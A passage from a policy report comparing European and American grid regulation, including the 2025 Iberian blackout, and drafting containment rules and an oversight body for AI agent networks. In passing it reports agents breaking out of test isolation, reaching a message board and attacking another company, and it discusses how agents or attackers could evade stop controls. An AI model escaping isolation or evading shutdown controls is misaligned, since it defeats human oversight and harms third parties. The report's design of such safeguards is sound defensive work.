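
The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of imports, because the three areas had different demand and reserves, and MISO also had to cut off customers when its lines became overloaded. But the difference is too large to dismiss.

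Texas could have more links to other grids and still control its own market, because the Federal Power Act lets FERC order a connection without taking over the state's rates. But the links would have to reach past SPP and MISO South, which were short of power themselves in February 2021, to areas further east that had milder weather and spare electricity.

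## How Europe does it with binding network codes

Texas regulates its own power market but has to follow NERC's standards. EU countries also run their own power systems but follow common technical rules called network codes. The European Commission adopts the codes as EU law, so they bind companies directly, without a vote in each national parliament. National regulators enforce them.

### Who writes a code

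ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, usually writes the draft. ACER, the EU's agency of energy regulators, revises it before the Commission decides. The EU's 2019 electricity regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets out the steps:

1. The Commission picks subjects every three years and asks ACER for a guideline on what a code should achieve. ACER has up to six months.
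2. The Commission asks ENTSO-E for a draft within 12 months. A committee that includes ACER and some of the affected companies helps to write it.
3. ACER consults the industry and revises the draft within six months.
4. The Commission adopts the code. A committee of national governments votes on operating rules, while the European Parliament or the Council can block connection and emergency rules within two months.

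If ENTSO-E misses its deadline, the Commission can ask ACER for a draft, and if ACER fails too, the Commission can write its own. The industry cannot vote down a code. The first three steps should take at most about two years, but the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to adopt the code.

### What the codes require

The system operation code, adopted in 2017, is legally a "guideline" but is as binding as a network code. It requires grid operators to set security limits, test the effect of losing equipment, manage voltage, exchange data, train staff and coordinate maintenance. It also requires an expert investigation after a major incident.

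The emergency and restoration code requires each operator to have a defence plan and a restart plan. In continental Europe, the defence plan must include automatic load shedding in steps between 49 and 48 Hz. Operators and the companies they rely on for a restart must have voice communications that work for at least 24 hours without outside power. Black-start units must be tested at least every three years.

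The generator connection code specifies what a plant's equipment must be able to do, such as stay connected through a disturbance. It sorts plants into four types, A to D, by size and connection voltage, and the smallest plants have the fewest duties. It applies mainly to new plants, so it changes the grid slowly. Countries can add more detailed rules to any of the codes if the additions are compatible with EU law.

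The generator code took almost five years, from ACER's guideline in July 2011 to the Commission's adoption of the code in April 2016. Amending it has also been slow. ACER proposed a new version in December 2023, but in 2025 a Commission official told the Grid Connection European Stakeholder Committee that adoption "remains on hold". He hoped work could begin once the Commission finished revising a different set of rules.

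VDE FNN, a German forum for grid engineering, complained about this "deprioritisation" and called for quick publication. The Commission consulted on a draft in July and August 2026, about 31 months after ACER's proposal. MLex's *Updated EU electricity grid connection rules for generators open for consultation* (2026) reported that the Commission expected to finish the rules later that year. By the start of December, the Commission had apparently not adopted them.

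### Regional centres that can be refused

Regional coordination centres check the plans of grid operators in several countries. A centre can issue a "coordinated action" that operators must carry out for two tasks: calculating how much power can cross borders and analysing the security of the grid. An operator may refuse if the action would breach its security limits, which it defines itself under the system operation code, but it must explain its reasons to the centre and the other operators.

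On everything else, including restarting the grid, the centres only make recommendations. The operators also fill the centres' management boards, although the regulation requires the centres to act independently of the operators' interests. National governments in a region can jointly give their centre more authority.

### 28 April 2025

Just after 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by rising voltage.

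Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both. For each of its three phases, its net supply is roughly:

Q = B × V² − X × I²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed electrical properties of the line. If the line carries less current, it absorbs less reactive power and the voltage rises. The higher voltage then makes the line supply more reactive power.

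In the half hour before the blackout, power flows and voltages twice began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators calmed these oscillations with a joint procedure that included cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by about 208 MW |
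| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, which removes 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz disconnect, which removes 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, which removes 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
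| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the collapse is complete |

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. At a typical power factor of 0.98, a 500 MW fall in output removes about 100 megavolt-amperes of reactive absorption. Each plant that disconnected therefore raised the voltage for the others.

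Spain's rules let the 400 kV grid reach 435 kV, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left little margin between the two limits. Some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

Shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The reactors had to be switched by hand, and staff who had disconnected some when the oscillations lowered the voltage had no time to reconnect them. Some conventional power stations also failed to provide enough voltage support for the required 75% of the time, and they faced no financial consequence.

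Wind and solar plants could also have done more to control voltage, but a connection code that requires equipment does not by itself ensure that the equipment is used. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, found that Spain had long required these plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. Spain planned to start in late 2025.

### Why load shedding did not help

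Load shedding worked as designed in both countries, and the expert panel found that it met the applicable requirements. But the plants were disconnecting because voltage was too high. Cutting off customers removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Bialek (2026) explained in a lecture at Cambridge that this raised the voltage further, and more generators disconnected.

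The Spanish government also accepted in its report that load shedding may have contributed to the blackout (Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*). The shedding probably only sped up the collapse, because the peninsula was already falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Designers of automatic cut-offs for AI agents should likewise check whether stopping one kind of failure would make another worse.

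More inertia would not have kept the peninsula's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's either, according to the panel's simulations. A larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Load shedding can also fail simply because an isolated part of the grid has too little generation. In July 2025 part of the Czech grid separated from the rest, and automatic load shedding could not stop the frequency there from falling (ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026)).

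### What the panel recommended

The panel made 22 recommendations by most counts. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) and other accounts describe the main ones:

- Keep the 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV throughout Europe.
- Make generators respond to voltage instead of absorbing reactive power in a fixed ratio.
- Review protection settings, and require small generators in particular to ride through high voltage.
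- Redesign defence plans so that they can deal with fast changes in voltage.
- Test black-start plants, and keep communications working for at least 24 hours in an emergency.

Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said that operators could carry out any of the recommended measures tomorrow (Swissinfo's *Expertos europeos recomiendan medidas de control de voltaje*). That may be true of the engineering, but requiring every European generator to ride through high voltage depends on the connection code, which the Commission was still revising more than a year and a half after the blackout.

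For communications, better enforcement might have helped more than another rule. The emergency code already required 24 hours of backup, yet voice systems at local distribution companies and generators failed and slowed the restart. Supply took up to 12 hours to return in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain.

### Who was to blame

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denied any wrongdoing (PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026)). Aelec, which represents the large power companies, blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from large spinning generators that can help control voltage. Aelec's president also said Red Eléctrica had ignored repeated signs of weak voltage control (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*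 (2026)). The government's report criticised some power plants for disconnecting before voltage reached the legal limit.

Critics of the government pointed to its reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants. Pedro Fresco, the head of a renewable energy association, replied in *Un año después del apagón, sí sabemos sus causas* (2026) that renewables were never the cause. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects the idea that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia.

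The panel's findings don't fully clear any of them. Aelec's point about synchronous plants is reasonable, since running more of them could have provided more voltage control, but some of those already running had not provided the control the rules required. Fresco is right that wind and solar plants can control voltage, but the way they operated that day made the cascade worse. Spanish rules allowed the fixed ratio, the narrow voltage margin and the lack of penalties, so the government and the regulator share responsibility too.

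The dispute continued after the panel finished. In October 2026 the CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator, reprimanded Red Eléctrica for poor coordination. The regulator wanted the company to control the power stations that restart the grid more closely, and warned that nobody had fully tested the restoration process (González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

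### An investigation by the industry and its regulators

After the 2006 split, Europe's grid operators investigated themselves. The panel that investigated the 2025 blackout had more outside members. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists 49 members, 30 from ACER and national regulators and 19 from grid operators and regional centres. The panel's chairs came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected.

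This makes it hard for the operators to control the findings, but it doesn't make the panel fully independent. Red Eléctrica had one member on the panel and the CNMC had three, and both had an interest in how it judged Spain's practices and rules. ENTSO-E had also congratulated the Spanish and Portuguese operators on their rapid recovery in the press release that announced the investigation. A panel needs people who know the Spanish grid, but they could give evidence without helping to write the conclusions.

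The panel said it did not intend to assign liability and left that to national authorities. After the panel's interim report in October 2025, Kurmayer wrote in *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes* that the grid operators had "shied away from singling out" anyone. But the final report criticized operators, generators and regulation, so there is little sign that the panel protected Red Eléctrica.

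Missing data may have limited the inquiry more than bias did. Distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, and several plant owners told the panel they had no fault records. Two inverter manufacturers supplied data voluntarily. The panel could not establish why some plants had disconnected.

### Europe and America compared

Counting blackouts won't show which system works better. The two grids differ in their equipment, weather and markets, and very large failures are too rare for a useful comparison of rates.

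| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the pen | ENTSO-E drafts, ACER revises, and the Commission adopts and can write its own text | The industry drafts and votes through NERC, and FERC can order changes but can't write them |
| Speed | The generator code took almost five years to write, and its revision had taken three by December 2026 | PRC-029 took just under two years from FERC's order to approval, while EOP-004-5 spent three years in drafting and ballots |
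| Penalties | Each country sets its own | One federal system, with a maximum of about $1.58 million per violation per day in 2025 |
| Control in real time | National operators decide, with advice and some coordinated actions from regional centres | Reliability coordinators can order other companies to act |
| Cross-border reach | Codes bind directly throughout the EU, with some national exceptions | Canadian provinces and Mexico adopt standards under their own laws |

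Europe has no industry veto like NERC's, but the Commission can still cause delay by leaving a finished proposal waiting while it works on something else. FERC can give NERC a deadline, but the regulation gives nobody a similar power over the Commission. A public body that can rewrite a proposal, and must do so by a fixed deadline, would avoid the main weakness of each system.

The European process also gives grid operators an unusual advantage. They draft the connection rules that generators must follow, while generators can only advise and comment. ACER acts as a check by revising the draft, but it still relies on text the operators wrote.

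The American system is clearer on penalties. EU law requires national penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but it doesn't set amounts for breaches of the codes. The Commission can itself fine companies up to 1% of turnover, but only for giving it false or incomplete information or for failing to supply information on time. National penalties may suit local conditions, but a country that enforces the codes weakly can put its neighbours at risk.

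American coordinators have more authority in an emergency, but that authority would probably not have prevented the blackout in Spain and Portugal. The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected, too soon for anyone to give a useful order. The Spanish and French operators were cooperating in the half hour before, and the panel's chairs said that the studies available beforehand gave no sign that the system could fail. A coordinator would have needed better voltage studies as well as the authority to give orders.

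On paper, Europe has the stronger cross-border arrangement, because a code takes effect throughout the EU without separate national adoption. But ENTSO-E (2026) has members in 36 countries and the EU has only 27, so applying the codes to the rest of the grid requires other agreements. Even inside the EU, a common code can allow a dangerous exception. Spain's voltage limit for its 400 kV grid was 435 kV. Portugal's was 420 kV, but it lost power in the same blackout.

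## Draft interoperability and containment rules for agent networks

European network codes set out what a power company's equipment must do when a neighbour's equipment fails. AI agents have no equivalent. Their shared protocols mostly cover how two parties connect, with little on how thousands of agents should behave together in an emergency. The eight draft rules below illustrate what could fill this gap. No organization has adopted them, and their numbers are examples that would need testing.

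### What already exists

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic gave to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched the same year, lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that A2A moved to the foundation in August 2026, backed by more than 150 organisations, including direct competitors. The foundation is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

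An A2A agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added version negotiation and cryptographic signatures, which let a recipient check who published a card and whether anyone has altered it. But *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing is optional. Another Agentic AI Foundation page points out that A2A also doesn't describe what an agent calls inside its own process. A company that delegates a task therefore can't tell from the protocol whether the other agent depends on the same cloud provider as its own agent.

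MCP has firm rules about versions. According to the July changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), every request now states its protocol version, a mismatch produces a standard error, and a feature marked for removal must stay available for at least 12 months. MCP's handling of identity is less developed. In a roadmap updated in August, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledge that its authorisation assumes a person with a browser, while the caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone who isn't there. They also worry that MCP's features for long-running work could end up without a shared way to cancel it.

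In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, started a programme to foster industry-led standards and open-source protocols for agents, according to its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles, including that each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and that its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST accepts that today's standards don't fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

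That month, NIST also issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The document's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include pausing agents similar to a faulty one, keeping logs that agents can't alter, and checking that shutdown controls work before a restart.

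These practices cover only "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, because the agent then counts as instructed. Prompt injection is one of the most likely ways for a fault to spread between companies. Parnes (2026), a security company's co-founder, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. The practices call for notifying affected parties, but they are voluntary.

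NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between companies as future work. No existing protocol or guide requires agents from different companies to reduce their traffic together.

### Rules for working together

| Rule | Who must comply | Requirement | Test of compliance | Grid precedent | Likely failure |
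|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent operators | Give every agent a signed ID that leads to a registered operator, and link sub-agents to the agent that created them | For a random sample of actions, the operator names the agent and the person responsible within an hour | NERC's register of companies | Criminals steal or rent valid IDs |
| Slow and stop | Agent operators and model providers | Carry out a signed "slow" or "stop" message within ten seconds and confirm it | Unannounced tests count how many agents respond in time | Reliability coordinators' orders, which the recipient repeats back | An agent has a connection that the control doesn't cover |
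| Logs and incidents | Agent operators and model providers | Record each action with its time, agent ID, model version and a shared tracking number, and report serious incidents within 24 hours | An auditor follows sample tasks from one company to the next | EOP-004, the standard on event reports | Companies keep huge logs that nobody can match up |
| Version changes | Model providers and protocol maintainers | Give 14 days' notice of a change that could affect behaviour, and release it to 5% of traffic first | Release records and the results of tests with connected systems | Grid operators' exchange of relay settings | Providers label ordinary changes as urgent fixes |

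*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) catalogues most of the tools for these rules in some form. It compares training an agent to behave well to training a driver, and external systems to traffic lights and speed cameras. An agent network needs both, since even a well-trained agent can receive a bad instruction.

The identity rule doesn't require operators to publish their names. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the information and release it when needed, for instance to a victim taking legal action. Internet providers already do something similar with their customers' details. A public register could expose whistleblowers, and criminals could use a leaked list of IDs to find agents that handle money.

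An ID also shouldn't serve as a safety certificate. A body that can't yet measure whether an agent is safe should certify only who is responsible for the agent. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

For the second rule, "slow" would reduce an agent's outgoing traffic to a stated share of its normal level. "Stop" would block new actions but briefly let the agent finish or reverse an action that is dangerous to abandon, such as a half-completed transfer between accounts. This exception needs a strict limit, because a compromised agent could claim that all its actions are urgent. For the same reason, the operator should enforce both messages outside the agent, by blocking its traffic or cancelling its credentials. The Agentic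 AI Foundation already hosts agentgateway, which sits between agents and the systems they use and could apply such limits.

The rule on logs would have helped only partly in July 2026, when OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Agents that break out of a test can omit a tracking number. But a service could limit traffic that lacks one, and an honest operator could search its records for the number a victim reports. MCP already has a convention for passing tracking data between systems through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through software. The convention would also need a common incident report.

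Version numbers in MCP and A2A describe the protocol, so a provider can change the model behind an agent without changing either number. In 2006, E.ON Netz brought forward a power line's switch-off and told neighbouring grid operators only a few hours ahead, which showed them the danger of short notice. The draft rule should still let providers fix a security flaw immediately and explain afterwards, since 14 days' notice would give attackers time to exploit it.

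### Rules for containing a failure

| Rule | Who must comply | Requirement | Test of compliance | Grid precedent | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one supplier | Operators of agents that do essential work | Keep that work going after the loss of any one model or cloud provider | A yearly drill that disconnects each provider in turn | The N-1 rule | The backup runs in the same data centre |
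| Staged cuts | Agent operators, and the gateways that carry their traffic | Cut traffic by 15% of its normal level at each of at least three thresholds | Simulations of set faults, and live tests of the limits | Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) | A few highly connected agents keep the fault going |
| Separation | Operators of large groups of agents, and platforms that host them | Divide agents into groups that can work for 24 hours without exchanging messages | Drills twice a year in which testers try to cross the boundaries | Planned islands | Agents find an unplanned route between groups |
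| Ride-through | Agent operators and makers of agent software | Wait a random time before retrying, and stagger any switch to another provider | Simulated outages of ten seconds, two minutes and half an hour | PRC-029, the standard for wind, solar and battery plants | Software with the same default settings acts in unison |

The first of these rules could be very expensive. If n providers of equal size share the work and the others must take over everything when one fails, each can normally run at no more than:

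maximum load = (n − 1) / n

That is 50% with two providers, 67% with three and 80% with five. Keeping so much computing power idle would be wasteful for minor work such as booking restaurants, so the rule covers only essential work, meaning work whose interruption could injure someone or halt a service that others rely on. An operator could also comply by having people take over. The drill should check the quality of the backup's work as well as whether it responds, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions.

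Spare capacity is not enough if agents react badly to an outage. Suppose three equal providers each run at 60% and one fails. The other two can absorb its work by running at 90%. But if agents send every displaced request twice, the load on each rises to 120%, and both could fail.

Requiring agents to wait a random time before retrying is a simple remedy. If 10,000 agents lose their connection, spreading their retries over five minutes gives the provider about 33 requests a second instead of 10,000 in one second. MCP's July revision makes such a rule more useful, because a client that loses its connection partway through a response must now resend its request as a new one with a new ID. A repeated payment request should also carry a number that stays the same across attempts, so that the recipient can recognise a duplicate. Waiting delays urgent work, so a hospital's agents might need a reserved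 share of the remaining capacity.

Isolation is harder to guarantee for agents than for parts of a grid, where an open circuit breaker leaves no path for the current. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents still found a message board in July 2026. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls, and to plant decoys that reveal an escape. A drill that only switched off the official connections would miss any other routes the agents had found.

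Chan and colleagues propose separate "agent channels" into services such as payment systems. A service could then suspend agents' access while a malicious instruction was spreading, without cutting off human customers. This works only if agents use the channel instead of the ordinary website, so Chan and colleagues suggest making the channel more attractive with looser everyday limits. They think this opportunity may not last, because agents are getting better at using websites designed for people.

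### A worked example of staged cuts

Suppose that a faulty agent contacts c other agents a minute, corrupts each with probability p, and stays active for t minutes before someone or something catches it. The earlier formula for how many new faults each one causes then becomes:

R = c × p × t

With 8 contacts a minute, a probability of 0.2 and detection after one minute, R is 1.6. A single faulty agent then leads to about 110 active ones after ten minutes, since 1.6 to the tenth power is 110. The spread dies out if R is below 1, which requires a cut in traffic of more than:

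1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5%

Each cut in the draft rule removes 15% of the original traffic, so one cut lowers R to 1.36, two lower it to 1.12 and three lower it to 0.88. If each cut instead removed 15% of the *remaining* traffic, three would lower R only to 0.98.

Even with R at 0.88, the fault fades slowly. Starting from 110 active faulty agents, it would spread to about 800 more, and the number of active ones would take about 37 minutes to fall to one. A fourth cut would lower R to 0.64, the additional faults to about 200 and the time to about 11 minutes. A body writing such a rule should therefore aim for an R well below 1. Operators also couldn't restore traffic early, because returning a single block after three cuts would bring traffic back to 70% of normal and raise R to 1.12.

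The result also depends on assumptions that a real network could easily break.

| Change to the example | R before cuts | R after three cuts | What would bring R below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.88 | Three cuts |
| Detection takes two minutes | 3.2 | 1.76 | Five cuts |
| Agents accept a third of bad messages | 2.67 | 1.47 | Five cuts |
| Agents resend each blocked message once | 1.6 | 1.28 | Counting retries against the limit |
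| 5% of agents handle most of the traffic | 9.2 | 5.06 | A limit on each agent's contacts |

If the gateway blocks 45% of messages at random and agents retry each blocked message once, about 80% get through instead of 55%. A fixed allowance that includes retries prevents this increase.

Hubs do the most damage. Suppose that 95% of agents have 4 contacts a minute and 5% have 84, so the average is still 8. Busy agents are more likely to receive a bad message and also pass it to more agents. If they receive messages in proportion to how many they send, the relevant number of contacts is:

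Σcᵢ² / Σcᵢ = 46

Cutting every agent's traffic by the same percentage would require removing 89% of all traffic to stop the spread. Limiting each agent to 8 contacts a minute would remove only 47.5% and lower R to 0.88, which is low enough to stop it. But hubs are often busy because other agents depend on them, so limiting a payment service's agents could itself cause an outage.

Separation works best early. If the network has 20 equal groups and the faults are scattered at random, about 14 groups would still be fault-free after four minutes, but probably none would be after ten.

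### What should trigger the cuts

Agents have no single reading like frequency, so a rule would have to combine several signals.

| Signal | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic volume | Floods of messages and retries | A busy shopping day looks similar |
| Errors and delays at providers | Overload of a shared service | False information can spread without causing errors |
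| Near-identical instructions from different operators' agents | Malicious instructions that copy themselves | An attacker can reword them |
| Contact with decoys | Agents outside their permitted area | A fault may spread entirely within that area |
| Growth in confirmed faults | Any spreading fault that investigators recognise | Confirmation may come too late |

Growth in confirmed faults comes closest to measuring R, but early counts are unreliable. If investigators expect 8 new faults in a minute, the actual count will often fall anywhere from 5 to 11 by chance alone.

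Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That supports an automatic "slow" when two different signals agree. A network-wide "stop" would do much more harm if it were a mistake, so a person should approve it. Warnings and security fixes should stay exempt from both, since either could delay the repair, and should use a channel open only to a few verified senders.

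### Who bears the loss

Equal cuts are quick, but most of the loss falls on operators whose agents did nothing wrong. If investigators know which model or software is at fault, they should pause the agents that use it first. They could pause agents without a valid ID next, and equal cuts would be the fallback.

Exempting some traffic means the rest must be cut further. If 20% of traffic is exempt, the remaining traffic must fall by 56% to cut the total by 45%. In the worked example, exempting more than 62.5% of traffic would keep R above 1 even if all other traffic stopped. Operators would have an incentive to claim their work is essential, so the rule needs a cap on exemptions and someone to check the claims.

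The operator or provider responsible could compensate the others afterwards, if the logs are good enough to identify it. When nobody can be identified, insurance could cover part of the loss. Chan and colleagues, writing about systems for undoing agents' mistakes, argue that developers and users have less reason to prevent mistakes if someone else pays for them. They suggest premiums and deductibles as a partial answer.

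### False alarms and attacks

Suppose a signal is checked every minute and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. It would produce about 526 false alarms a year. Requiring two such signals to agree would reduce that to roughly one every two years if their errors were independent, though in practice a major news event could set off both. Requiring agreement would also miss more real faults. If each signal detects 90% of them, and their errors are independent, both would detect only 81%.

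Automatic cuts should expire unless a person renews them, to limit the harm from a false alarm. But the time limit can't be too short. In the worked example, if three cuts began with 110 active faulty agents and expired after 15 minutes, about 16 faulty agents would still be active and the spread would resume.

An attacker might try to trigger the cuts, perhaps to disrupt a competitor. They could use thousands of fake agents to flood the network with messages or file false incident reports. Counting signals by registered operator and capping each operator's weight would make this harder, though an attacker could still take over a real operator's agents.

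A forged "stop" message would be more damaging. Signatures help until someone steals a key, so a "stop" that affects several operators should need approval from two organisations. Getting the second approval takes time, and at the growth rate in the example, the number of faulty agents grows about tenfold in five minutes. A "slow" message should need only one approval, since an attacker who can cause a brief 15% cut gains much less than one who can halt everything.

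Attackers could also adapt to the limits. After three cuts, an attacker who raised the chance of corrupting each contact from 20% to 23% would restart the spread. Operators need to know each other's thresholds, or their limits may conflict, but publishing the thresholds would show attackers how much activity would go unnoticed. Operators should share them confidentially and change them from time to time.

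## Setting up such a body for agent networks

Nobody currently has the authority to make rules like these binding. AI companies and officials proposed several new bodies in 2026, but mainly to test powerful models before release, not to supervise how different companies' agents interact.

### Who has proposed what

The most detailed public plan came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. He proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator. As described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI labs would fund the body, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of the board seats. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in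 the US market.

The Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relays an account based on unnamed sources. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were unclear. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 and apparently had not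 by early December.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Australia has also chosen a public regulator. Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026) reports that Australia's new rules should include compulsory reporting of AI risks and independent evaluation of the most advanced models.

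No one appears to have published a detailed design for an AI body modeled on NERC. Covino's short article for CEPA comes closest. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' safety group, could grow into a standards and enforcement body under a technically competent agency. He doesn't say which companies would register, how they would vote or how the agency would change a rule.

A model could pass every test in Hassabis's plan and still power agents that flood a struggling cloud provider with retries. A body for agent networks would therefore need agent operators and cloud companies as members, as well as labs.

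### A council or a statute first

A voluntary council could start within months and, like NERC before 2005, could have draft standards ready when a law passed. But its founders could shape that law to suit themselves, since NERC largely wrote the law that governs it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulators can fill a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

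It seems better to let a council begin with voluntary work, such as a common incident form and joint drills, while Congress writes the law. Passing a statute first would settle who is in charge, but Congress might take years to act, and the new regulator would have few tested standards to enforce. The law should let other bodies apply for certification too, so that the council can't assume it will be chosen.

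### One body or several

Section 215 allows only one ERO. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose competing private regulators instead. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and would license and audit the regulators against those outcomes. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write requirements, monitor its customers and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks its AI systems. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators might oversee.

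The obvious danger is that a company will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent that, which could work for a common and measurable harm like fraud. It would work less well for rare cascades. Suppose that a good regulator's customers cause a major failure once a decade on average and a bad one's cause two. The chance of seeing none in three years is:

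good regulator: e^(−0.3) = 74%

bad regulator: e^(−0.6) = 55%

The government would often see a clean record from both and have no basis for revoking the bad regulator's licence.

Agents from different companies also need the same format for a "stop" message and compatible limits on traffic. One body should therefore write the common rules, but several licensed evaluators could compete to test whether companies follow them.

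### Whom to register

NERC registers companies by function, an approach that would suit agent networks because one company may build a model, run agents and host other companies' agents. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Function | Reason to register | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | One faulty update can affect every operator that uses the model | Customers' agents take 5 million actions a day |
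| Agent operator | It answers for what its agents do | 100,000 actions a day, or any essential work |
| Platform or gateway | It can slow or block agents' traffic | Carries traffic for 50 operators |
| Protocol host | It publishes specifications but usually carries no traffic | No registration, but a role in drafting |

Suppose that 10 operators each run agents that take 5 million actions a day, 200 operators account for 100,000 each, and 20,000 small ones account for 500 each. Registering the 210 largest operators would cover 70 million of the 80 million daily actions, or 87.5%. But if 60% of the remaining actions depend on one model, a faulty update to it would affect 6 million actions a day, more than any single registered operator runs. Registering the model's developer would close much of that gap without registering 20,000 small companies.

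Hassabis would exempt start-ups, which makes sense for a body that tests the most powerful models. In a body that supervises agent networks, the same exemption could leave out a small company that handles payments for thousands of others. The essential-work test is meant to cover such companies.

### Which agency should supervise

NIST has issued much of the federal guidance on agents, but it doesn't enforce rules, and companies might tell it less if it did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already oversees the horseracing authority. It also enforces competition law, so it could judge for itself whether a proposed rule would shut out rivals, but it would need many more engineers. A new agency would have a clearer mission but would probably take longest to set up.

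The FTC, with NIST as its technical adviser, looks like the quickest workable choice to oversee the body. It should have FERC's powers to approve a rule, remand it, and direct the body to write one by a deadline. It should also have the power to amend a rule, which FERC lacks.

### Foreign operators and open models

Hassabis wants his tests to cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how a US body would make Chinese developers take part. The most practical way is to make access to customers depend on it. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to require testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. A US payment service could likewise refuse high-volume agent traffic from foreign operators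 that have neither registered nor met an equivalent foreign rule.

Hadfield and Clark suggest that one country could recognise tests done by a licensed private regulator in another. That would save companies from repeating the same test, but governments would first have to trust each other's licensing. A broader agreement may not come soon. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Britain hopes to conclude one at the G20 summit in November 2027.

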